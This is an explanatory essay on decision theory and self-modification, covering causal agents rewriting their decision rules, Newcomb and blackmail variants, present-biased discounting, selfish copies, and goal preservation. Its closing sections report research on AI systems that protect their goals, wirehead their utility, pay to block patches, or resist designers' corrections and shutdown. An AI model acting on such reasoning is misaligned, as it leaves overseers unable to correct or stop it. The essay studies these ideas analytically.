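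Suppose the agent misses that chance to rewrite itself and gets another one after it has been copied. Let *p* be its probability that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and end up with 1. The agent wanted the same things at both times, but its view of what it could bring about had changed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent's target drifts over time, and the agent has reason to stop the drift while it can.

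### What the rewrite covers

A causal agent that expects many predictors doesn't need a separate commitment for each. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes a general rule that the agent could adopt at a time *t*, which is to do from then on whatever it would have committed itself at *t* to do in the situation it faces. This resembles freezing beliefs in the coin games, except that here the agent freezes its view of what its choices can cause.

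Logical decision theorists call the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". Logical decision theory is the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory. In the usual description, which Arbital gives, a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am becomes an agent that follows logical decision theory about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about correlations formed before. A correlation here is a match between the agent's choice and something the choice doesn't cause, such as a prediction or a clone's choice. The rewritten agent cooperates with a selfish clone made at 8am but defects against a clone made at 6am, even though that clone gained the same power at 7am and rewrote itself in the same way.

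The clock time is shorthand for whether the rewrite can influence the other side of the correlation. If a predictor makes her prediction at 9am from a brain scan she took at 6am, a rewrite at 7am doesn't change the scan, so the agent ignores her prediction. Oesterheld adds that the rule gives the agent no reason to cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, because they don't descend from its future self.

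Sometimes an agent cannot rewrite itself early enough to affect a prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. At any later point, a causal agent will prefer to take both boxes. A predictor who relies on the agent's age and school grades poses much the same problem, since rewriting a decision rule changes neither.

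### Predictors at 6am and 8am

Suppose a causal agent first gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will play two Newcomb games at 9am, each with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. The predictor for one game examined the agent at 6am, and the predictor for the other will examine it at 8am. Both work by studying how the agent is built, and both are perfect, so they foresee any rewriting.

| | 6am predictor's game | 8am predictor's game | Total |
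|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Rewrite chosen at 7am | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rewrite a 5am self would have chosen | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

At 7am the agent could adopt the rewrite in the bottom row, which would make it take one box in both games. Why doesn't it? Let *p* be its probability that the 6am predictor filled her box. By causal reckoning, the two rewrites are worth

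$$\text{one box in both games:}\quad 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{one box in the 8am game only:}\quad 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000$$

Leaving the 6am game out of the rewrite is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. The agent can work out that *p* is 0, because a perfect predictor foresaw at 6am that it would leave her game out. In that case it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and still leaves the game out. Its arithmetic is correct, its goals haven't changed since dawn, and it knows exactly how much richer the other kind of agent gets.

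At 5am, the agent would have used the same rule but chosen a different rewrite, because neither examination would have happened yet. It would have judged the 7am rewrite $999,000 better than no change and $999,000 worse than the rewrite it would have made at 5am.

As with the unlocked plan in the coin games, the same edit can also be worse than no change. If the agent planned at 5am to take one box in both games, and at 7am it deletes the part of the plan about the 6am game, the total falls from $2,000,000 to $1,001,000 by the 5am self's estimate.

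These results don't require perfect predictors. If each predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected total is $22,000 with no rewrite, $1,001,000 with the 7am rewrite and $1,980,000 with the 5am rewrite. An evidential agent's expected total is $1,980,000 without a rewrite, because it already takes one box from both predictors.

The example depends on how the 6am predictor works. If she simulated the agent's whole morning, the agent at 7am might be the simulated one, as in the coin game. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with an even chance of being the simulated agent, taking one box in an ordinary Newcomb problem is worth $499,500 more than taking two by CDT's own standard. An agent that reasoned this way at 7am would include the 6am game in its rewrite.

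Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts, and that causal theorists facing such a predictor should take one box. But with these prizes, EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and Neal describes predictors who could manage that today with statistical patterns. People facing these predictors have no reason to think they are simulations, and Neal says they should take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues also find limits to the simulation argument. In some problems, other agents' behaviour jumps as the agent's policy changes, and no reasonable way of dividing the agent's probability among possible copies always makes CDT compatible with the policy that was best in advance.

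### Retro blackmail

The 6am predictor only withholds a prize. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits the same gap in the rewrite.

They begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty can predict the system perfectly from its source code. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the only way to stop it is for the system to wire him $100 million within a day. He is very averse to risk, so he releases it only if he is confident the system will pay. A causal agent that finds the virus already released would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can tell this from its code, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If the agent had been able to rewrite itself before he got the code, it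 would have made itself refuse to pay, and he would not have released the virus.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent knows this. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes that chance into account. If he can tell from the original code that the agent would make itself refuse his demand, he won't release the virus. The agent therefore still seems able to protect itself.

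A causal agent doesn't take the chance. The researcher bases his forecast on the agent's old code, and the agent can't now change that code or what follows from it. So the agent treats the forecast as fixed and compares its own losses in each case.

| Researcher's forecast from the old code | Agent leaves itself alone | Agent makes itself refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It will refuse, so no virus | $0 | $0 |
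| It will pay, so he releases the virus | −$100 million | −$150 million |

On this view the rewrite never helps, and it costs the agent $50 million if the researcher releases the virus. If the agent gives probability *q* to a forecast that it will pay, it expects the rewrite to cost 50*q* million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein point out that *q* could be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the patch. The researcher, who can follow this reasoning in the agent's code, releases the virus and gets $100 million.

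Being an agent that would pay can be a disadvantage even if he predicts imperfectly. Suppose he is equally accurate about agents that would pay and agents that would refuse, and acts on his best guess. An agent that would refuse then expects to lose less than one that would pay if he is right more than 60% of the time. At exactly 60%, each expects to lose $60 million.

Rewriting itself sooner wouldn't help the agent either. The researcher bases his forecast on the agent's original code, which the agent sees as beyond its influence from the moment it exists. Even if it became Son-of-CDT at that moment, it would still pay him. In the 6am predictor's game, a 5am self would have wanted something else, but no earlier self of the blackmailed agent thought it could affect the forecast. Only the programmers could have affected it, before they finished writing the code, and if they had followed CDT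 themselves, they would have written an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't leave a system to repair its own decision theory, since a causal agent would resist some of the repairs.

The gap also affects bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A causal responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing. At 7am it would rewrite itself to reject low offers from anyone who studies its code later, because they would then offer more. But if a proposer studied its code at 6am and decided to offer $1, the rewritten agent still accepts.

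### What would the agent turn itself into?

A reader of Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) imagined a conversation in which two firm believers in CDT decide to commit themselves now, in case they ever meet a predictor. They want a commitment that covers every problem of this kind, and after a lot of mathematics they arrive at something close to functional decision theory, without ever doubting CDT. Another reader, dxu, replied that they would take one box only if the predictor examined them after the conversation. If she examined them earlier, they would take both boxes, even if she had foreseen how the conversation would end.

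Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging, suggested in a comment on the same essay that one could think of a causal agent as not caring about anything outside the future it can affect. As time passes, more events fall outside that future, so the agent in effect keeps losing parts of its values. Becoming Son-of-CDT stops further loss but doesn't reverse past loss. This fits the two games, where the 7am rewrite gets the agent the million from the 8am predictor but doesn't change what the 6am predictor put in the box. However, "not caring" is a little misleading. The agent would be delighted to learn that the 6am predictor had filled her box, and it would pay someone to sneak a million dollars into it. It just doesn't think its own choice of boxes can put money there.

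A more serious objection is that the 7am formula takes for granted what the agent will meet after 7am. A causal agent picks whichever rewrite it expects to have the best effects, and those depend on what others reward. As Carlsmith puts it, it can be rational "to self-modify into any old thing" if powerful beings are rewarding irrationality. If one of them will pay you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth making yourself believe it, even though it's false. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a predictor who rewards only agents that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A causal agent that expected to meet enough such predictors would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically, a rule unrelated to logical decision theory.

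Defenders of the formula can restrict it to fair problems. According to Arbital, functional decision theorists count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent would behave in any situation, not on other features of its algorithm. This excludes problems that reward an agent for reasoning alphabetically or for holding false beliefs about France. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons.

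But fairness in this sense doesn't guarantee that the agent will make itself take one box. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, which uses the same two boxes as Newcomb's original problem. A demon has worked out what you would do in the original, and she has put the million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes there. Everyone sensible takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and people who would take two get $1,001,000.

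Suppose a causal agent at 7am will face exactly one of these games, with a perfect predictor who examines it later. Let *r* be the agent's probability that the game is Newcomb's Revenge. A disposition to take one box in the original problem is worth 1,000,000(1 − *r*) + 1,000*r*. A disposition to take two is worth 1,000(1 − *r*) + 1,001,000*r*. The disposition to take two is better if *r* is above 999,000/1,999,000, which is just under one half.

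Schwarz sees no reason to think either game is more likely. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people constantly judge our characters to decide whether to trust us, and hardly anyone punishes us for being trustworthy. That seems right about ordinary life, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on an empirical claim.

Newcomb's Revenge is less of a problem for the 7am formula itself. A functional agent that considered both games when choosing its policy would make the same calculation and could also take two boxes in the original game. So an agent that becomes a two-boxer because it expects the demon still treats later predictions as a functional agent would. The formula does fail when there are prizes for alphabetical reasoning or for beliefs about Paris, because the agent can't win them through its conduct alone.

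The formula can also leave out predictions that a causal agent would want to cover. Suppose the 7am rewrite might prompt the 6am predictor to examine the agent again and refill her box accordingly. Covering her game costs $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 if she looks again, so the agent will cover it if the chance of that is above one in a thousand. Real predictors often revise their opinions, so a causal agent might seldom find a prediction it could safely ignore. The retro blackmailer is different because he only ever looks at the original code.

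### The causal theorist's answer

Causal theorists can accept every figure in the example of the two predictors and still deny that the 7am self has done anything wrong, because by 7am no one can affect the 6am prediction. Neal makes this part of the definition of Newcomb's problem by having the agent deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Deliberating earlier might influence the prediction.

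The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, imagines a conversation between Rachel, who took both boxes and got $1,000, and Irene, who took one and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000 behind. Rachel says she does, but she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she doesn't think Irene chose well among them. Because of how the predictor had classified Rachel, $1,000 was the most she could get. The 7am self could say the same to the 5am self. It would like to have been the type that the 6am predictor rewards, but rewriting itself now would only cost it $1,000.

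Arbital replies that Rachel dooms herself by believing that she has no control over her type. Her decision procedure is still working out its answer, and her type is whatever answer it gives. She could have been a one-boxer in the same sense that anyone could act differently than they do. Rachel can answer that this conflates her next action with the earlier state that the predictor used. Nobody disputes that her procedure settles what she does next, but the predictor formed an opinion from her earlier state, which her present thinking didn't produce.

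Carlsmith thinks this answer fails for perfect copies. Imagine two identical deterministic programs in separate rooms that receive exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard will appear on the other's, and neither can make the two boards differ. An agent that reasons "even if he cooperates, I do better by defecting" is thinking about an outcome that can't occur. Carlsmith notes that this argument works equally well before and after the copying, so he sees no reason for the agent to change its mind in between.

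A causal theorist can agree that the whiteboards will match and still say that neither program causes the other to write anything, because each only follows the code they share. The two sides agree about the outcomes but disagree about whether a guaranteed match is enough for the agent to treat the other program's choice as depending on its own. If it is, the 7am self should have included the 6am game in its rewrite.

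The causal answer is more appealing when the prediction is old and not very reliable. Carlsmith, who would take one box himself, feels drawn to taking both if the predictor is his long-dead great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time. An evidential agent would still take one box, because it values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. A causal agent would take both, and it would never have wanted to rewrite itself to take only one, because the great-grandfather made his prediction before the agent existed.

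## What happens when each self favours its own moment or its own person?

An agent whose goals refer to "now" or "me" can turn against its earlier plan even if it learns nothing new and nobody predicts what it will do. For example, an agent that always cares most about how today goes will favour Monday on Monday and Tuesday on Tuesday. Philosophers call such goals indexical, the term for words like "now", "here" and "I", whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

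The proof that the two selves can't disagree assumes fixed goals. An agent with indexical goals violates this assumption without adopting a new aim. It would describe what it wants in the same words at both times, but it assigns a different value to the same outcome at each time.

### Favouring the present

Most people give a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked how discounting affects a plan. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period, chooses the schedule that looks best today, and is free to reconsider it later.

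Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving weight to a future date. He might value champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, or because of how far away the date is. The weight he gives his birthday stays the same as the date approaches, but a weight based on distance changes. People who discount by distance will generally abandon their plans, even if their tastes and means turn out exactly as they expected.

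Present-biased discounting gives the present extra weight over every later date. In the simplest version, the present counts 1 and every later date counts 1/2. Suppose at each of times 1, 2 and 3, an agent with these weights can either take 6 immediately or get 10 one period later.

| What the agent does at times 1, 2 and 3 | Value at time 0 | Value at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits every time | 15 | 15 |
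| Takes 6 at time 1, then waits | 13 | 16 |
| Takes 6 every time | 9 | 12 |

At time 0 all the payments are in the future, so a payment of 10 is worth 5 and one of 6 is worth 3, and the agent wants to wait every time. At time 1, the 6 counts in full while the 10 is still worth only 5, so the agent takes the 6. It still intends to wait at times 2 and 3, but at time 2 it takes the 6 again for the same reason. It ends up in the bottom row, which it ranked last at both time 0 and time 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes this pattern, in which a series of decisions serves the agent's long-term concerns very badly.

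Now suppose the agent can first rewrite itself at time 1. It can freeze its preferences, so that at every later choice it still gives time 1 a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of 1/2. At time 1 it takes the 6. At times 2 and 3, the frozen weights make 6 worth 3 and 10 worth 5, so it waits for the 10. The time-0 self values this outcome at 13, which is 4 more than with no change but 2 less than the 15 it would have secured by freezing its own preferences. If there are *N* such choices and the agent freezes its preferences at time *n*, the time-0 self values the result at 3*n* + 5(*N* − *n*), so it loses another 2 with each period of delay.

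The same act can also be worse than no change. If the agent already had an editable plan to wait every time, the time-1 self would delete the first step and keep the rest. The edit would be a gain of 1 by the time-1 self's reckoning, from 15 to 16, but a loss of 2 by the time-0 self's.

In Strotz's terms, the freeze replaces a weight based on a moment's distance from the present with one based on its calendar date. The agent used to favour whatever moment it was in, but after the freeze it favours only time 1, so once time 1 has passed it treats all the remaining dates alike.

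### Naive and far-sighted planners

Strotz distinguished people who don't foresee that they will change their minds from people who do. He called the first group spendthrifts, and later writers usually call them naive. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes naive agents as solving the whole problem afresh at every moment, as if they would carry out the answer. Shefrin (2025) gives procrastination as a standard example, in which people put off until tomorrow what they could do today, then put it off again when tomorrow comes.

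A naive agent can procrastinate over self-modification too. Suppose it faces a hundred choices between 6 now and 10 later, and that freezing its preferences takes effort that counts as 5 when it is made. At time 1, freezing immediately would improve 99 later choices by 2 each, for a net gain of 193. Freezing at time 2 would improve only 98 choices, but the agent at time 1 gives that later effort half weight, for a net gain of 193.5. So the agent decides to wait until time 2. At time 2 waiting looks better again, and the agent never freezes its preferences. If it realised that delaying once meant never doing it, it would freeze them at time 1. Strotz noticed the same habit in people who resolve to start saving next month or to quit smoking after the weekend.

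According to Strotz, a person who foresees the conflict can either bind the later self or do what he called consistent planning, which is to reject any plan one won't carry out and choose the best of the rest. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes consistent planning as guessing what one's successors will do and choosing one's own consumption accordingly. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) treat the agent's selves as players in a game and prove that an agent that knows its preferences will shift always has a rational policy of this kind.

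But foresight doesn't always help the earlier self. Suppose an agent that halves the value of all later rewards owns a bottle of wine worth 6 if opened at time 1, 10 at time 2 and 16 at time 3. At time 1, a naive agent values these options at 6, 5 and 8, so it decides to wait until time 3. At time 2 it compares 10 with 8 and opens the bottle. A far-sighted agent knows at time 1 that it would open the bottle at time 2, so waiting is worth only 5 to it and it opens the bottle at once. The time-0 self values the naive agent's result at 5 and the far-sighted agent's at 3.

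If the agent could freeze its preferences at time 1, it would wait until time 3 to open the bottle, which both selves like best. The freeze would not leave the time-0 self worse off, because the time-1 self already didn't want to open the bottle at time 1.

In the choices between 6 and 10, the agent may also treat its current choice as evidence of its later ones. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory that temptation is a prisoner's dilemma between a person's selves at different times. A sober alcoholic would like to binge one last time today and be sober from tomorrow. But tomorrow's self will be much like today's, so if he drinks today, he has less reason to believe that he will stop tomorrow.

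In a long series of choices with no known end, the current self loses 1 by waiting but gains 2 for each later self that also waits. An agent that thinks its choice now is a reliable sign of even one later choice will therefore wait. If it then gains the power to freeze its preferences, it no longer needs to set itself an example, because it can take 6 today and still guarantee that it will wait from tomorrow. The current self gains 1 and the time-0 self loses 2, so the time-0 self was better off when the agent couldn't rewrite itself.

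### Discounting at a constant rate

Strotz also worked out which agents avoid this conflict. Let *d*(*n*) be the weight an agent gives to a benefit *n* periods away. After one period passes, a date that was *n* + 1 periods away is only *n* away, and one that was *n* away is *n* − 1 away. The agent will rank every pair of payments on those two dates as it did before only if their relative weight hasn't changed, which means that

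$$\frac{d(n+1)}{d(n)}=\frac{d(n)}{d(n-1)}$$

If this holds for every *n*, each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number δ, so *d*(*n*) = δⁿ, which is exponential discounting. The later self's weights on the future are then the earlier self's multiplied by a constant, and that doesn't change which plan is best.

An exponential discounter can be impatient. It waits for the 10 if δ is above 0.6 and takes the 6 if δ is below, and it makes the same choice whether it decides in advance or on the spot. With a δ of 0.5, it takes the 6 every time, just as the present-biased agent does, but its time-0 self approves of that choice.

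*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that people in experiments reverse their preferences in ways that fit hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting. Standard hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward *n* periods away by 1/(1 + *n*). A hyperbolic discounter offered 6 now or 10 next period values the 10 at 5 and takes the 6. One period earlier, it would have valued the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 3.33, and chosen to wait for the 10.

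Rationality does not require a constant discount rate either. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists adopted exponential discounting because it was easy to work with, and Paul Samuelson, who first proposed it, stressed how arbitrary his assumptions were. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the prospect into account. He suspected that most people are born discounting in some other way and that their parents teach them to act as if their rate were constant.

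A present-biased agent that could rewrite itself at time 1 would make an exception for the present and be patient from then on. It wouldn't become an exponential discounter who waits every time, because it would lose 1 by doing so. Exponential discounting is the only consistent form if the agent applies the same function of distance in time at every date. Lattimore and Hutter let the function change as the agent ages. The selves can then agree under many other weightings, including the frozen one, as long as the relative weights of the remaining dates stay the same.

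### A selfish agent and its copy

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest decides how to divide the income from an estate, and each brother cares about the others but has his own favourites. Every year the eldest dies and the next takes over, so the family's plan changes even though nobody has changed his mind. Only one brother is in charge at a time, but if someone copies an agent, both successors exist at once.

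Wei Dai describes such a case in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*. Someone is about to copy a selfish agent, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent cares about both copies, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. Afterwards, the chooser cares only about itself and takes the one unit for itself.

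Suppose each copy can pay $10 so that the other gets $100. The original wants both to pay, because each would then end up $90 richer. Once the copies exist, both refuse if each treats the other's choice as fixed, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

Copies that follow EDT might still pay, since each can take its own payment as evidence that the other will pay too. Armstrong (2011) bases a decision theory for copies on such beliefs about how their decisions are linked, and defends it on the practical ground that agents who follow it gain. No such link exists if only the copy in a red room gets the choice while the copy in a blue room sleeps. Paying then costs the red-room copy $10 and benefits only someone else, so it refuses whether it follows CDT or EDT. The original, which cared equally about both copies, would have counted the payment as a gain of $90.

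This conflict doesn't need a predictor. In the coin game, the $1,000 depends on what someone thinks the agent would have done, but here the $100 arrives only if the red-room copy actually hands over $10. The mugged agent could also say that the world in which it would have won isn't real. The red-room copy can only say that the blue-room copy is someone else, because the blue-room copy is a real person who goes without $100 if the $10 isn't paid.

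One might object that the agent's goals never changed, because it always wanted the best for whichever copy it would turn out to be. Before the copying, it had an even chance of being either one, so a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. Then it learned that it was the one who pays. On this view, the conflict is another case of learning a fact, in which what the agent does in the red room affects what it gets if it is in the blue room.

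But the original could have known in advance everything that would happen in both rooms, so when the red-room copy wakes up, it learns only which person to call "me". Whether we call this a change of goals or a discovery seems to be mostly a matter of words, since either way the original wants the payment and the copy refuses it.

### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Dai's post describes three ways to design a selfish agent. One is to have it value only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the reward signal it receives. Another is to write a detailed description of the agent into its goals when it is created, and never change those goals. The third is to have the agent start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

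Only the agent with a fixed description of itself has no reason to rewrite its values. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves beforehand. Dai doubts that people have the stable design, because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves. One commenter replied that a goal can point to its owner without describing him, much as a memory address refers to data on the computer that holds it. That may well explain how people can be selfish, but it doesn't prevent the conflict, because after the copying the same pointer refers to a different person in each room.

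An agent that has become selfish in this way can freeze its values by replacing "me" with a fixed description, such as "the copy that woke in the red room, and anyone copied from it". It can also rewind its values to what they were before it stopped caring about the other copy.

Suppose someone copies the agent on Monday and puts one copy in a red room and the other in a blue room. On Tuesday the red-room copy can rewrite itself. It must then decide whether to pay $10 so that the blue-room copy gets $100. On Wednesday someone will copy the red-room copy, and one of the two new copies will face the same decision about the other. The original agent counts everyone's money equally, while the red-room copy counts only its own money and that of its later copies.

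| What the red-room copy does on Tuesday | Value to the original | Value to the red-room copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its values alone | $0 | $0 |
| Freezes its values | $90 | $90 |
| Rewinds its values | $180 | $80 |

If the copy freezes its values, it refuses to help the blue-room copy, but its own successors will help each other. If it rewinds its values, it pays in both cases. Rewinding is $10 worse than freezing by the copy's current values and $90 better by the original's.

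Dai thinks an AI with the third design would freeze its values, since it would judge the change by the values it has now. He suggests that people judge themselves by something less well defined, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that it was a mistake to stop caring about others just because of an observation, and undo the change.

It is hard to know how far back an agent should go. The red-room copy could go back to Monday, but the original had presumably already narrowed its concern in response to earlier observations. Dai notes that someone who rewinds to before the first observation is no longer selfish at all. Present bias raises a similar problem. If the time-1 self went back to the time-0 self's weights, it would wait every time and lose 1 by its current weights. But the time-0 self was also biased, towards time 0. An agent that went back to before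 the first date it ever faced would give every date the same weight and so have no present bias.

Dai doesn't choose between freezing and rewinding. He mentions that we could instead keep the unstable values, because we may care about not making decisions in too alien a way.

### Why a constant discount rate doesn't help the copies

Exponential discounting doesn't resolve the copies' disagreement, because it governs how an agent weighs dates and the copies disagree about how to weigh people. If the $10 and the $100 change hands on the same day, the discount rate shrinks both amounts equally and doesn't affect the choice, so a perfectly patient agent has the same problem as an impatient one.

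An agent can discount the future steeply and remain consistent if its discount rate is constant, but selfishness towards copies has no equivalent of a constant rate. Suppose an agent is copied, and each copy gives itself a weight of 1 and the other copy a weight of *w*. The original gave both copies the same weight, because either would be its successor. The copies' relative weights therefore match the original's only if *w* is 1, in which case neither copy is selfish towards the other.

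However, the red-room copy needs to care about the other copy only a little more than a tenth as much as about itself to pay the $10, since it will pay if 100*w* is more than 10. With *w* at 0.2, for example, it would still disagree with the original when the benefit is smaller, such as over whether to pay $10 so that the other gets $40.

An agent could also favour one copy from the start. If the original cared twice as much about whoever woke in the red room, and both copies kept that preference, the earlier and later selves would not conflict. But the blue-room copy would then have to care more about the red-room copy than about itself, so it would not be selfish in the usual sense.

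In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists indexical values among the open problems of decision theory. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has no such values, but people seem to have them. A commenter compared disagreement between copies to hyperbolic discounting, since both are conflicts between versions of one agent. The commenter argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so an agent that doesn't is irrational. The commenter also thought that rational agents should be able to settle such conflicts by negotiating with themselves.

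The argument for committing in advance is sound before the copying, when the agent still cares about both successors. But if nobody made the commitment, that argument gives a selfish red-room copy no reason to pay. Negotiation is more promising for copies, because they exist at the same time. If the blue-room copy is awake and can make a binding promise to return $50 of its $100, paying leaves the red-room copy $40 richer and the blue-room copy $50 richer. The time-1 self can't make such a deal with the time-2 self, because if it passes up the 6, its successor gets 10 but can't send any of it back.

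## Can it be rational to drop a goal that one's earlier self held?

An agent can also come into conflict with its earlier self by replacing one goal with another, as the woman did when she gave up on the botanical garden and bought a boat. According to a well-known argument, a rational agent that controls its own goals will prevent such a change.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose an agent wants stamps and is considering making itself want coins instead. It can judge the change only by its present goal. A later self that wants coins will collect fewer stamps, so the agent keeps its goal.

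Hibbard (2012) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, mathematically defined agents that choose acts by their expected future utility would not choose to modify their utility functions even if they could. Omohundro had argued this informally.

By the same reasoning, if the stamp collector somehow becomes a coin collector, it will refuse to change back, because a later self that wants stamps would collect fewer coins.

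### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only some agents. At each time step *t* in their model, the agent acts in the world, picks the utility function *u*ₜ₊₁ that it will use from the next step on, and then observes something. It can leave itself unchanged by picking the function it already has. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies them by a constant γ below 1, so the agent has no present bias.

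Let *h*ₖ be everything the agent has done in the world and observed up to step *k*. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which the agent at step *t* could value an act:

$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

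A hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present goal, *u*ₜ, but overlooks that an edit will change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but foresees what the edited agent will do. In expectations marked "ig", the agent predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, while in those marked "re", it predicts that each action will be chosen by the policy it has at the time.

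Suppose a stamp collector has two days left. If it keeps its goal, it gets 5 stamps today. If it agrees to become a coin collector, it gets 6 today. Tomorrow it can pick up either 10 stamps or 20 coins. Each stamp is worth 1 to a stamp collector and nothing to a coin collector, and the reverse is true of coins. For simplicity, this example leaves out discounting and the limit of 1 on utilities.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of becoming a coin collector |
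|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 + 10 = 15 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| Ignorant | 5 + 10 = 15 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Realistic | 5 + 10 = 15 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Only the realistic agent refuses. The hedonistic agent accepts because it will have 20 coins and will want coins. It judges today by the new goal too, so it gives today's 6 stamps no value. The ignorant agent accepts to gain one extra stamp, wrongly assuming that it will still collect stamps tomorrow. The hedonistic and ignorant agents each end up with 6 stamps instead of 15, which their earlier selves would count as a loss of 9.

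Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every possible outcome a 1. This brings the highest total the model allows, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface, earns a reward for winning, and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1 by typing a command. If the AI is hedonistic, it uses the command and then has no further interest in chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop the AI.

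An ignorant agent is exactly indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it, if it would act the same way in the world in both cases. It doesn't seek out edits to itself, but it may ruin itself by accident. In the stamp example, the extra stamp breaks the tie between keeping the goal and changing it.

For a realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its original utility function, they prove that

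$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

at every history *h* that the agent actually reaches. Here π₁ is its original policy, πₜ is the policy it has by step *t*, and *Q*₁ is the realistic value of an act by the original utility function. However often the agent has rewritten itself, then, its next act is as good by its first goal as the act its first self would have chosen.

In the proof, the agent has acted optimally up to a given step and is considering a new policy that would act worse than the old one after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, adopting the new policy would lower its expected value as measured by the original goal, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. It may still make harmless edits, such as one that lets it compute the same answers faster. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself.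 Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of an ignorant agent.

These results assume that the world does not respond to the edit itself. In the stamp example it does, since agreeing to the change brings an extra stamp. One stamp isn't enough to persuade the realistic agent, but 16 stamps today would be, because 16 is more than 15. Its earlier self would also approve. The driver in the hitchhiker example likewise responds to how the agent has modified itself.

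### Which goal does the agent protect?

A realistic agent protects the goal it has when it gains the power to edit itself, which may not be the goal it began with. Everitt and colleagues mention an AI whose designers want it to revise its utility function as it learns more about what they value. If it is realistic, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. It will also resist if the designers try to correct a mistake they find in its first utility function.

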